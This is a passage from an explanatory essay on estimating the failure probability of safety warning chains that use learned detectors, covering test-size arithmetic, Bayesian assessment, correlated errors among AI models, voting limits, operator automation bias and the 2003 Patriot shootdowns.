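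The example also assumes that the camera works, is calibrated and stays mounted, that the data arrive intact and in order, and that nothing else in the scene resembles a No Entry sign. These simplifications are reasonable for a worked example, but a camera that repeats its last frame would give the network 12 copies of one image. Anyone assessing the whole chain has to add such faults to the tree as separate events or include them in the tests.

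### The operational profile

A test supports a failure probability only if its cases resemble those the model will handle in use. Engineers describe those cases with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of demand and the probability of each. Ladkin gives the example of a company that sells fair coins. It has tested them indoors in summer, but a customer wants to toss them in a windy beer garden on winter evenings. The time of day should make no difference, but the wind might. The company can vouch for its results only where the conditions that affect tosses match those in its tests.

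A learned detector's failure probability depends directly on the profile. In the earlier rain example, a tenth of hazards occurred in rain and each detector's failure probability was 0.02. At a site where three-tenths of hazards occur in rain, the same detector, which fails with probability 0.11 in rain and 0.01 otherwise, has a failure probability of 0.3 × 0.11 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.04.

*Formal and Practical Elements* asks applicants to list every condition in which an aircraft's learned model will operate, such as weather, time of day and runway type, and the expected proportion of each. These proportions are usually uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), on groups of AI agents, divides the demands into classes of similar difficulty, estimates a failure probability for each class, and counts how often each class appears in a usage log. Because a short log is weak evidence, the method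 gives a range for each class's proportion instead of a single figure.

With a common setting of that method, the range for a class that appears k times in a log of M demands runs from k ÷ (M + 2) to (k + 2) ÷ (M + 2). Suppose a log contains 50 hazards, five of them in rain. The share of hazards in rain then lies between 0.096 and 0.135, and the detector's failure probability between 0.0196 and 0.0235. If heavy snow never appears in the log, its share lies between zero and 0.038. A detector that always fails in snow could therefore have nearly three times the failure probability estimated without it. The method can put a number on the leap-year problem in this way, but only for conditions that someone thought to list.

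### How many tests are enough

Suppose a detector fails with probability p on each demand, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Once that chance has fallen to 0.05, a flawless test supports the claim that the failure probability is no higher than p, at 95 per cent confidence. Solving for n gives approximately:

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

| Claim | Failure-free evidence needed |
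|---|---|
| Detector in the invented chain, 0.02 per hazard | About 150 hazards |
| Runway-sign aid, 0.0002 per sign | About 15,000 approaches |
| Reactor protection, 0.001 per demand | About 3,000 demands |
| Car as safe as US drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | About 275 million miles |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure, one in a billion per hour | About 3 billion hours |

IEC 61508 has a table based on the same arithmetic. Ladkin agrees with Daniels and Tudor that engineers can't take a number from it until they have shown that their trials are independent and match the operational profile.

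Requiring a flawless test is also a harsh way to judge a learned model. A detector that misses one hazard in 100, half the rate the invented chain allows, has a 78 per cent chance of missing at least one hazard in 149 and failing the test. The developers need to start again only if they change the software after a failure, although Daniels and Tudor say that a failure means starting again. If the developers leave the software alone, they can continue the test, and about 240 hazards with a single miss support the same claim. A larger test that allows some misses is therefore better for models that are expected to make mistakes. If a detector misses 20 of 1,000 staged hazards, its estimated failure probability is 0.02, with an upper limit of about 0.029 at 95 per cent confidence.

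Testing alone cannot establish very small failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli considered a system whose permitted probability of failure during a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Finding and fixing bugs through testing would also take too long. Extending the trend from one experimental program, Butler and Finelli estimated that the last bug that had to be fixed would take about 340,000 years to appear. Rushby's *Aircraft Software Certification* puts the practical limit of random testing at a failure probability of about 0.0001 per demand.

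Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on their work, they calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they match the US fatality rate. They concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens or hundreds of years to drive the hundreds of millions or billions of miles that such claims require. Fleets have since grown, and 3,000 cars each driving 200 miles a day would cover 275 million miles in about 15 months. But a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would probably have about three deaths in that distance, and its developers would probably update the software several times before then.

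The difficulty with testing warning chains is instead the shortage of recorded hazards. Butler and Finelli note that a system with rare inputs can be tested much faster than real time, and a detector could process 150 recorded hazards in minutes. But if a site has one hazard every ten years, recording 150 there would take 1,500 years. Testers have to stage hazards or borrow recordings from other sites, and the result is only as good as the match between those hazards and the site's own.

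### Starting from earlier evidence

Developers usually know something about a model before the final test. They may have tested similar detectors or used an earlier version for years. Bayesian methods combine this evidence with the new results. An assessor chooses a prior distribution, which gives how likely each possible failure probability seems before the test, and then updates it with the outcomes. The prior is the weak point, because few assessors could justify a complete distribution, and different priors give different answers.

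Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, such as 80 per cent confidence that the detector misses at most 0.5 per cent of hazards. The method then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference as the assessor specifies more of the prior.

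Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the detector misses no more than 0.02 of hazards. In the least favourable prior, the 80 per cent sits exactly at 0.005, and the other 20 per cent sits just above 0.02, where a bad detector is most likely to get through the test. After n hazards without a miss, the confidence in the claim is at least:

0.8 × 0.995^n ÷ (0.8 × 0.995^n + 0.2 × 0.98^n)

It reaches 95 per cent after 103 hazards. The number depends strongly on the starting confidence:

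| Confidence before the test that the detector misses no more than 0.005 | Hazards without a miss needed for 95% confidence in 0.02 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 194 |
| 80% | 103 |
| 90% | 50 |

An assessor who starts at 50 per cent needs more hazards than the 150 or so from the simple rule. The numbers differ because the two methods use different kinds of confidence. The simple rule limits how often a bad detector would pass the test, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that this particular detector is good, given what the assessor already believed. An assessor who cannot defend starting at 90 per cent should not do so to save 100 tests.

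For ordinary software, careful development can supply the prior. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) treats the work DO-178C requires as evidence that a program probably has no faults. If an assessor is 99 per cent sure of that, and a faulty version would fail once in 1,000 demands, the program's failure probability is 0.00001 per demand. This argument doesn't work for a detector that is known to miss hazards, because evidence about its development can support a belief that its error rate is low, but not that it is zero.

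The bigger danger is that the test cases are related to each other, as Pai's images are. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that conservative methods can account for the assessor's doubts about independence instead of assuming it, though the same number of tests then gives less confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes proposals to gather evidence gradually, starting with a small deployment and expanding it only as safe operation raises the lower limit on predicted reliability.

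### Drift and retraining

An estimate of failure probability applies to one version of a model under one operational profile. Pai's calculation, for example, treats the miss rate per image as constant, which Pai warns is valid only while the input distribution stays the same.

Sometimes drift changes only how often each condition occurs. If testers have kept separate results for rain and dry weather, they can recalculate the estimate with the new shares, as in the move from 0.02 to 0.04 above, without running new tests. Drift can also introduce new conditions. Suppose a new type of aircraft comes to account for a tenth of the hazards, and the detector misses one in five of these aircraft. Its failure probability rises to 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.038, even though the model has not changed.

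Retraining produces a different model, which may detect the new aircraft but miss some that the old version detected, even if its average score improves. Pan and colleagues treat retraining as a repair and say that evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change, so developers have to retest whatever the change affects. Assessors can still use some of the old evidence as a prior. If an assessor was 95 per cent sure that the old model met its target, and is 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse, the confidence in the new model is at least 85 per cent before any new test. The 90 per cent needs its own evidence, and a better average score is not enough because the new model may still do worse in one condition.

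Repeated retraining also weakens the test. A detector that misses 3 hazards in 100 has about a 1 per cent chance of detecting all 149 hazards in a test. If developers retrain it after each failure without improving it, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is about 19 per cent, even with fresh hazards for every attempt. The developers therefore have to report every attempt, and the assessor has to require more evidence for the twentieth version than for the first.

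## When several learned models fail together

Testing one detector shows how often it misses a hazard, but not whether a second detector would miss the same one. The invented chain's latest failure probability, 0.0128, includes events that disable both links but is still calculated as if the detectors' misses were independent. Suppose the two detectors share 30 per cent of their misses because the same feature of the hazard defeats both. This share, like the chain's other figures, is illustrative.

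1. A shared cause makes both detectors miss with probability 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006. Each also misses by itself with probability 0.014.
2. One event disables both links with probability 0.001, as before.
3. If neither happens, each channel works with probability 0.995 × 0.996 × 0.986 ≈ 0.9771, and both miss the hazard with probability 0.0229² ≈ 0.0005.
4. Altogether, both channels miss the hazard with probability 0.0075.
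5. With the computer and the operator included, the chain works with probability 0.9925 × 0.999 × 0.99 ≈ 0.9816 and fails with probability 0.0184.

The probability of losing both channels is now about four times the earlier 0.0018 and nearly four times the budget of 0.002. The second channel is still worth having, because a chain with only one channel would fail with probability 0.04.

| Share of detector misses in common | Both channels miss | Whole chain fails |
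|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0018 | 0.0128 |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 0.0147 |
| 30% | 0.0075 | 0.0184 |
| 60% | 0.0133 | 0.0241 |
| All | 0.0211 | 0.0318 |

The channels meet their budget only if the detectors share no more than about one miss in 100. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical beta factors of 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed redundant equipment. Learned models seem to share considerably more of their failures than that.

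### How often models err together

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained image classifiers on standard collections of handwritten characters and everyday objects. Even when the networks had separate training data, different architectures and different starting weights, their errors had a correlation of about 0.60, where 0 means no association and 1 means that they always err together. At that correlation, the models in the invented chain would share about 60 per cent of their misses. These were small academic tasks, so the figure gives reason to doubt that models fail independently, but it is not an estimate for any real detector.

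Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, gave language models tasks closer in form to a detector's. In each task, 28 models approved or rejected 357 to 400 items, such as factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems or computer programs. Models from different families had a correlation of about 0.6 between the hidden scores assumed to lie behind their yes-or-no votes, which is a different measure from Gottschalk's. If two detectors with this correlation each missed 2 per cent of hazards, then when one missed a hazard, the other would also miss it about a quarter of the time. The invented 30 per cent is therefore within the range of the evidence, though no one has measured the figure for a warning chain.

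The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured a slightly different quantity, the rate at which two models choose the same wrong option when both get a question wrong. Among 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the average rate was 42 per cent, where random choice would give 13 per cent. Among 71 models answering another 14,042 questions, it was 60 per cent, where random choice would give 33 per cent. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and their departures from human ratings were also correlated.

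These figures show that models have similar misconceptions, which makes a wrong majority more likely. They do not show how often both models are wrong in the first place. For a redundant chain, the more useful quantity is the co-failure rate, the fraction of cases in which every model in the group is wrong. (Some papers call it beta, but it is not the beta factor.)

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often language models all fail on the same problem, using 67 models from 21 suppliers, ranging from the strongest then on sale to small open ones. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs of models predicted 2.1 per cent, and one that used each pair's own correlation predicted 2.3 per cent. On a harder set of problems, all the models failed on 13 of 298.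 A group of 18 models all failed on five of 63 programming problems.

### Why pairs of models do not reveal the whole group

The predictions were too low partly because correlations between pairs cannot determine how often three or more models fail together. Chen proves this with an example that fits in a small table. Imagine two groups of three models, A, B and C, and four equally common kinds of question:

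| Kind of question | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both groups, each model is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them. Independent models would have the same error rates, so the errors in every pair are uncorrelated. But the co-failure rate is zero in the first group and one in four in the second. Any formula that uses only pairwise figures therefore gives the same result for both groups.

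Which group is better also depends on how the designers combine the answers. If one correct detection is enough, the first group never fails. Under a majority vote, the first group fails on three of the four kinds of question and the second group fails on only one.

In the invented chain, each detector misses 200 hazards in 10,000 and the pair misses 62 together. A third detector might also share 62 misses with each of the others. All three might then miss the same 62 hazards, so the third would catch nothing that the pair misses, or there might be no hazard that all three miss. *Per-State Signatures* describes the same problem in equipment, where models with equal beta factors for pairs can differ in their predictions of larger simultaneous failures.

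In Chen's data, the gap between the true and predicted rates of joint failure grew with the number of models. The statistical model was right by construction for randomly chosen pairs, but for all 67 models the true rate was 2.5 times the prediction, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.7 to 3.4. A likely reason is that nearly every model fails on the same few problems, and averaging over pairs mixes these with ordinary disagreements. The gap also depends on the method of calculation: Chen first got a ratio of 32 by using the plain correlation between right and wrong answers in a formula that requires the correlation between hidden scores.

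### The ceiling on voting and routing

If every model is wrong, no rule that picks one of their answers can be right. This applies to a vote and also to a router, which is software that chooses a model for each question. Two limits follow:

- Highest possible accuracy = 1 − co-failure rate
- Largest possible gain over the best model = best model's error rate − co-failure rate

On the 330 mathematics problems, the best model was wrong 16.4 per cent of the time. A perfect router, which would have to know which model to trust on each problem, would cut that to 5.2 per cent, a gain of 11.2 percentage points. Chen trained routers on an easier mix of questions with 15 models, where the possible gain was 4.4 points. The basic router achieved about 9 per cent of that gain, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and stronger routers did no better. A language model used as the router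 always chose the model with the best overall score.

A majority vote can also miss many questions that at least one model answers correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of them, and the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent. Of the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87 per cent chose the same wrong option. Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to these shared errors. The equal weight given to weak models, the worst of which scored 57.7 per cent, probably contributed too.

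The vote still did better than 11 of the 15 models and much better than their average accuracy of 0.746. Voting therefore helps a user who does not know which model is best. But if 15 models with that average had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time.

A warning chain that alerts when either of two detectors reports a hazard misses only the hazards that both miss, which is the best it can do with those detectors alone. It also raises more false alarms than either detector would by itself. To do better, the designers need evidence from another source, such as the direct sensor data that helped officers reject the false warnings from NORAD.

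### Counting joint failures

Because testing models in pairs is not enough, testers have to run the whole group on the same cases and count how often every member fails. The Clopper–Pearson method turns that count into an interval for the joint failure rate. All the models failed on 17 of Chen's 330 mathematics problems, which gives an interval of 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. If the true rate were 3.0 per cent, 17 or more joint failures would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were 8.1 per cent, 17 or fewer would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. The lower end caps the accuracy of any voting or routing rule at 97.0 per cent, and testers can calculate this limit before anyone spends money building the rule.

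A count of zero also needs an interval. In a test of 52 models on 130 multiple-choice science questions, there was no question that every model got wrong, but the true rate of such questions could still be as high as 3 per cent.

For the invented chain, 1,000 staged hazards would produce about six joint misses, giving an interval of 0.2 to 1.3 per cent for the joint miss rate. To meet their budget, the detectors can miss together on only about 0.06 per cent of hazards, and showing this takes around 5,000 staged hazards without a joint miss. Testing a single detector against its miss rate of 0.02 takes about 150.

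Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that if a self-driving car had two independent perception systems, testing each separately would take about 28,700 times less data than testing them as one system for fatal failures. This reduction disappears if the testers have to prove independence with the same kind of rare-event data.

The interval covers only chance in the choice of cases, not errors in the test itself. An incorrect answer key, for example, makes every model look wrong. Among the hardest questions in the Colombian test, Manrique and colleagues found one with an inconsistent answer option and others that relied on a document the models had not been given. An assessor should remove questions with faulty answer options. Questions that rely on a missing document may belong in the count, because a missing document can also make every model fail in use.

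Testers can miss joint failures when they leave cases out. In another of Chen's tests, only 79 of 130 questions had a usable answer from all 18 models. The models did worse on the discarded questions, so the true co-failure rate was probably higher than the reported 12.7 per cent.

### What makes models fail differently

There is little evidence that training models on separate data makes them less likely to fail together. Gottschalk and colleagues' networks were trained on separate data and still made errors together, though the data came from one benchmark and probably had the same gaps. Detectors trained on recordings from different sites might differ more in their errors, but they could still fail together in snow if none of the recordings included it. Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty for making the same errors. This could reduce the average correlation between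 the networks' errors to zero, but it made the individual networks worse.

Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different types of sensor by giving each network a different two-dimensional view of a three-dimensional digit. This reduced the correlation between the networks' failures more than the other methods did, but not enough to justify testing the networks separately. Werling and colleagues also doubt that a car's different sensors fail independently.

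The best evidence from vision on varying the architecture is *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026). Nagao and Machida ran seven object detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and counted both missed objects and false detections. One detector, YOLOv8n, was wrong on 19.4 per cent of the items. YOLOv8n and four detectors of other designs were all wrong on 4.4 per cent. When YOLOv8n was given four extra camera views instead, it was wrong in all five views on 9.7 per cent. The cameras were at most 60 centimetres from the centre, so their views were similar.

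How often two models failed together also depended on which models were paired. YOLOv8n and its close relative YOLOv11n were both wrong on 14.5 per cent of items, compared with 7.1 per cent for FCOS and SSD, which have different designs. Both pairs had average error rates of about 19 per cent, so if errors were independent, both models would have been wrong on roughly 4 per cent of items. FCOS and SSD were both wrong nearly twice as often as that. All the images came from one simulated town, and the figures combine misses with false detections, so they do not convert directly into a miss rate for a warning chain.

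Buying models from different suppliers seems to help only a little. In Chen's mixed set of questions, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same supplier and 0.46 between models from different ones. On a harder set, it was 0.40 and 0.38. Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family after adjusting for the models' ability, and neither did *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Manrique and colleagues found that models grouped by strength, with Claude Opus 4.5 answering more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like another Claude model.

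Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by 6.6 percentage points in one set and 2.2 in the other. Accuracy mattered more in the second set, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. Coming from rival companies is therefore weak evidence that two accurate models will make different errors.

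Changing the format of a task can change the co-failure rate even when the subject stays the same. Chen took multiple-choice science questions, each of which at least one model had answered correctly, removed the options and asked for written answers. All 18 models then failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. Five language models graded the answers, and the co-failure rate ranged from 3.8 to 24.1 per cent depending on how many of them had to accept an answer for it to count as correct.

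If 52 models guess among four options, at least one will almost certainly be right by luck, but nobody will know which. A hazard detector has only two possible answers, so a group of poor detectors could have a very low co-failure rate just because one of them always raises an alarm. Testers should therefore report false alarms alongside joint misses.

### When a group is worth having

The strongest claims for voting assume independence. In Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the AI company Lyzr, five models that each err 5 per cent of the time reach an error rate of 0.11 per cent by majority vote. Li and Hai give a limit for correlated models, however many of them vote:

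lowest error rate = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ)

Here p is each model's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the models' hidden scores, and Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a probability. With p = 0.95 and ρ = 0.6, the limit is 1.7 per cent, about 15 times Patel's figure, but voting would still cut errors by two-thirds. Aksu proves more generally that as a group grows, a majority vote's error rate approaches the share of situations in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

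Asking the same model again gives the least protection. Li and Hai found a median correlation of 1.00 between repeated answers from one model, and a vote among three of them gave almost no improvement. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had three copies of a model infer a teammate's private signalling convention in a card game. A single copy was wrong 32 per cent of the time with a weaker model and 11 per cent with a much stronger one, but the chance that all three copies were wrong fell only from 16 to 9 per cent. If the stronger model's copies had made errors independently, that chance would have been 0.15 per cent.

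Teams of different models did somewhat better. In teams drawn from four Claude models, every member was wrong 7.5 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for copies of the strongest model, even though the mixed teams' members were less accurate on average. Chen compared six models of similar quality with repeated answers from the best one. When each group gave three answers, the mixed group was more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 ways of dividing up the data. On mathematics, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

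Similar quality is important when models vote together. When Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models of mixed quality, a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the group's best member on hard questions, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. Even among good models, the gain from voting can be tiny. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of other models' answers, and its best panel of three scored 89.61 per cent, 0.06 points above the best single judge.

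Voting is more likely to produce the correct answer when there are many ways to be wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that on open-ended problems, wrong answers may scatter while correct ones coincide, so the correct answer can win with less than half the votes. Voting among detectors that choose between "hazard" and "no hazard" lacks this advantage, because all the detectors that are wrong give the same answer.

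Repeated answers also use computing time that one model could spend thinking longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares the two options in a mathematical model. In that model, a large number of parallel attempts does better if their shared failures are rarer than the errors one agent would still make with unlimited time. Otherwise, the single agent is the better use of computing time.

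Combining models that make different errors can still reduce accuracy if the combining rule is poor. In Nagao and Machida's study, the detectors FCOS and SSD had the fewest shared errors of any pair. But accepting every detection from either one gave a mean average precision of 55.1, below the 57.0 that FCOS scored alone, because SSD was much weaker. A group of four detectors, with at least two required to agree, scored 60.9, above the best single detector's 58.8.

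Li and Hai found that most of the improvement over a majority vote came from setting the number of approvals required according to the losses from false approvals and false rejections. This reduced the average loss by 13 per cent even when they wrongly assumed independence, and accounting for the measured correlations brought the reduction to about 16 per cent.

In the invented chain, assuming that the detectors fail independently greatly overstates the advantage of letting either channel raise the alert over requiring both to agree. When only the links had a shared cause of failure, requiring agreement made a missed hazard about 32 times as likely as under the either-channel rule. With 30 per cent of detector misses shared, it is about seven times as likely, 0.052 against 0.0075.

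## The operator and the decision aid

Whichever voting rule the detectors follow, their alert goes to an operator, who has to decide whether to believe it. Even when the decision aid is very accurate, the alert is probably false. Suppose one period in 10,000 holds a real hazard, the aid detects 99 per cent of real hazards, and it gives a false alarm in one quiet period in 1,000. Over 10,000 periods, the operator can expect:

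- Real alerts: 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1
- False alerts: 9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10

Only about 9 per cent of alerts are real because the base rate, the frequency of real hazards, is low. Quiet periods are so common that a small chance of a false alarm in each one produces more alerts than the hazards do. An aid that caught every hazard would raise the share of real alerts only to 9.1 per cent. Cutting false alarms to one quiet period in 10,000 would raise it to about 50 per cent.

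An operator can improve on this with evidence that the aid did not use, such as a direct camera view. Suppose that view supports 90 per cent of real alerts and 5 per cent of false ones. By Aksu's rule, its support multiplies the odds that an alert is real by 18, so a confirmed alert has a 64 per cent chance of being real. However, the operator also dismisses one real alert in ten. If the operator looks only at the aid's own output, they cannot tell false alerts from real ones, and the odds do not change.

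### Too little trust and too much

Operators who see ten false alerts for each real one learn to trust the alerts less. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students work on another task while alarms sounded, and for most students the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true. An operator who did the same with the aid above would ignore about 91 real alerts in 100. A professional crew with lives at stake would probably do much better than students in a laboratory, but the invented chain's figure of 0.01 leaves little room for loss of trust.

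The opposite mistake is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated result without checking it properly. It grows when the aid has been right for a long time. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), which draws on the author's more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist on the Patriot air-defence system, argues that people are very bad at supervising automation because they have to stay alert while nothing happens and then take over in seconds. A US general described the job to Hawley as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

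Operators can also lose skill when an aid does part of their work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths. In procedures without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

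### Putting a probability on human error

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people fail at a task. An analyst divides the task into steps, gives each a basic error probability, adjusts it for conditions such as stress and time pressure, and combines the steps in a tree. The best-known method is THERP, which Guttmann and Swain developed for the NRC in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*.

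THERP also covers dependence, the effect of one error on the chance of the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that its five equations are all versions of one formula:

P(second error, given the first) = a + (1 − a) × k

Here k is the basic probability of the second error, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The role of a is almost the same as that of the beta factor for equipment. Suppose a second operator joins the first in the invented chain, and each has a basic error probability of 0.01. The last column uses the version of the chain in which the detectors share 30 per cent of their misses.

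| Dependence | a | Second operator errs, given the first's error | Both err | Whole chain fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0086 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 0.0091 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 0.0100 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0135 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0184 |

The chain comfortably meets its target of 0.01 if dependence is low, is right at the limit if dependence is moderate, and misses the target if dependence is high. An analyst who multiplied 0.01 by 0.01 would credit the second operator with a hundredfold improvement when the true improvement might be twofold.

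Two operators at the same display are probably near the bottom of the table. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) sets out a newer method that drops THERP's five levels. According to an NRC presentation, the method looks for dependence through a shared system, closeness in time, and shared personnel, location or procedure. Two people who watch one screen in one room, follow one checklist and answer one alert meet nearly all of these conditions. If a badly designed symbol makes a passenger jet look like a missile, it misleads both of them. If the first operator says "that's the visitor we were expecting", the second has a reason to stop looking.

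The numbers in the table have much weaker support than the idea behind them. Yang and Park note that THERP gave no documented basis for its degrees of dependence, and that the handbook recommended revising them. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure dependence, using students who raised a simulated reactor's power from 2 to 50 per cent. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, all above THERP's "moderate" level.

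That result is weak evidence so far. Each estimate rests on only one or two students who failed at both actions, out of 12 to 16 trials, and every pair on the published list had at least one such student. Because the same student performed both actions, a weak student could produce apparent dependence without one error causing another, and the data are of little use for estimating dependence between two different people. Dependence seemed lower when the two actions used different areas of the screen, which would be useful to designers if larger studies confirm it.

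Another approach treats dependence between human actions like common-cause failure in equipment. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, ask analysts to write a short account of how one misunderstanding could defeat several actions. If the account is believable, analysts add it to the fault tree as a single event under each of those actions. A change of crew, a different goal or a success between the actions can break the dependence.

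The probability of error also depends on the time available. For operators who pursue the wrong goal altogether, Thornsbury and colleagues recommend a probability of 0.0005 when there is less than an hour to recover and 0.00005 when there is more. The second value is lower because extra staff can arrive and question the first crew's view. These values are for nuclear plants, and operators in the invented chain have about 25 seconds. Even so, 0.0005 is five times the joint error probability in the table's "zero" row, so that row is hard to believe.

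Cheng and Mosleh (2025), in *Human Error Dependency Treatment in Human Reliability Analysis*, add that shared causes often lie in the organisation or the design, and that researchers have studied these causes too little. For example, two operators who never speak to each other may make the same error because they attended the same course.

### Experiments with professionals

Researchers can measure automation bias by planting errors in an aid's advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

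THERP's formula can put these results on the same scale as the table. Using the error rate with good advice as the basic rate gives a degree of dependence between adviser and radiologist of about 0.45 for the very experienced group and 0.75 for the inexperienced one. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the radiologists would likely have made more errors without any advice. Still, the first is close to THERP's "high" level and the second is above it.

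Training in AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a study in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received the recommendations unaltered, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent and the second 73.3 per cent. The planted errors show how people react to bad advice, but a chain with a better model would give bad advice less often.

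Aids can also help a great deal. The MASAI trial (Hernström et al., 2025) assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening in which either two radiologists read each scan without AI, or an AI system marked suspicious areas and sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers, against 262 in the other group, with false-positive rates of 1.5 and 1.4 per cent respectively. The AI group also needed 44 per cent fewer readings.

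Cancer was rare in this trial, at about six cases per 1,000 women, so a low base rate does not by itself make a decision aid useless. The AI directed the radiologists' attention, but they still had the original images and time to study them. Recalling a woman for another test is also reversible.

Results across many tasks are less encouraging. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better, probably because people who know the subject well can tell when to overrule the aid. The experiments predate the strongest current models, which will more often be better than the people.

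Most experiments last an hour or two, so they reveal little about fatigue. In INCOSE's *INSIGHT* (2026), Singh and Szajnfarber simulated 21 ways of dividing work between a person and an AI that guide a vehicle through a minefield. In one, the AI classified each road and the person approved the result if the AI's confidence was high enough. With every decision, the simulated person became slightly less accurate and slightly more willing to approve. On larger maps, this arrangement hit more and more mines, as did a person working alone, while the performance of the AI alone stayed steady. Singh and Szajnfarber assumed the rate of fatigue rather than measuring it, so their results are a reason to test operators over long shifts but can't be used to estimate how much performance would decline during a real one.

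### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The conditions were an extreme case of the base-rate problem. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. The batteries succeeded in eight of those engagements and probably in the ninth. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, the panel estimated that there could have been millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If there were two million, a one-in-a-million chance of shooting at each would be enough to produce two shootdowns.

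A British Tornado was the first aircraft lost. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), it was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Patriot sent the aircraft an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

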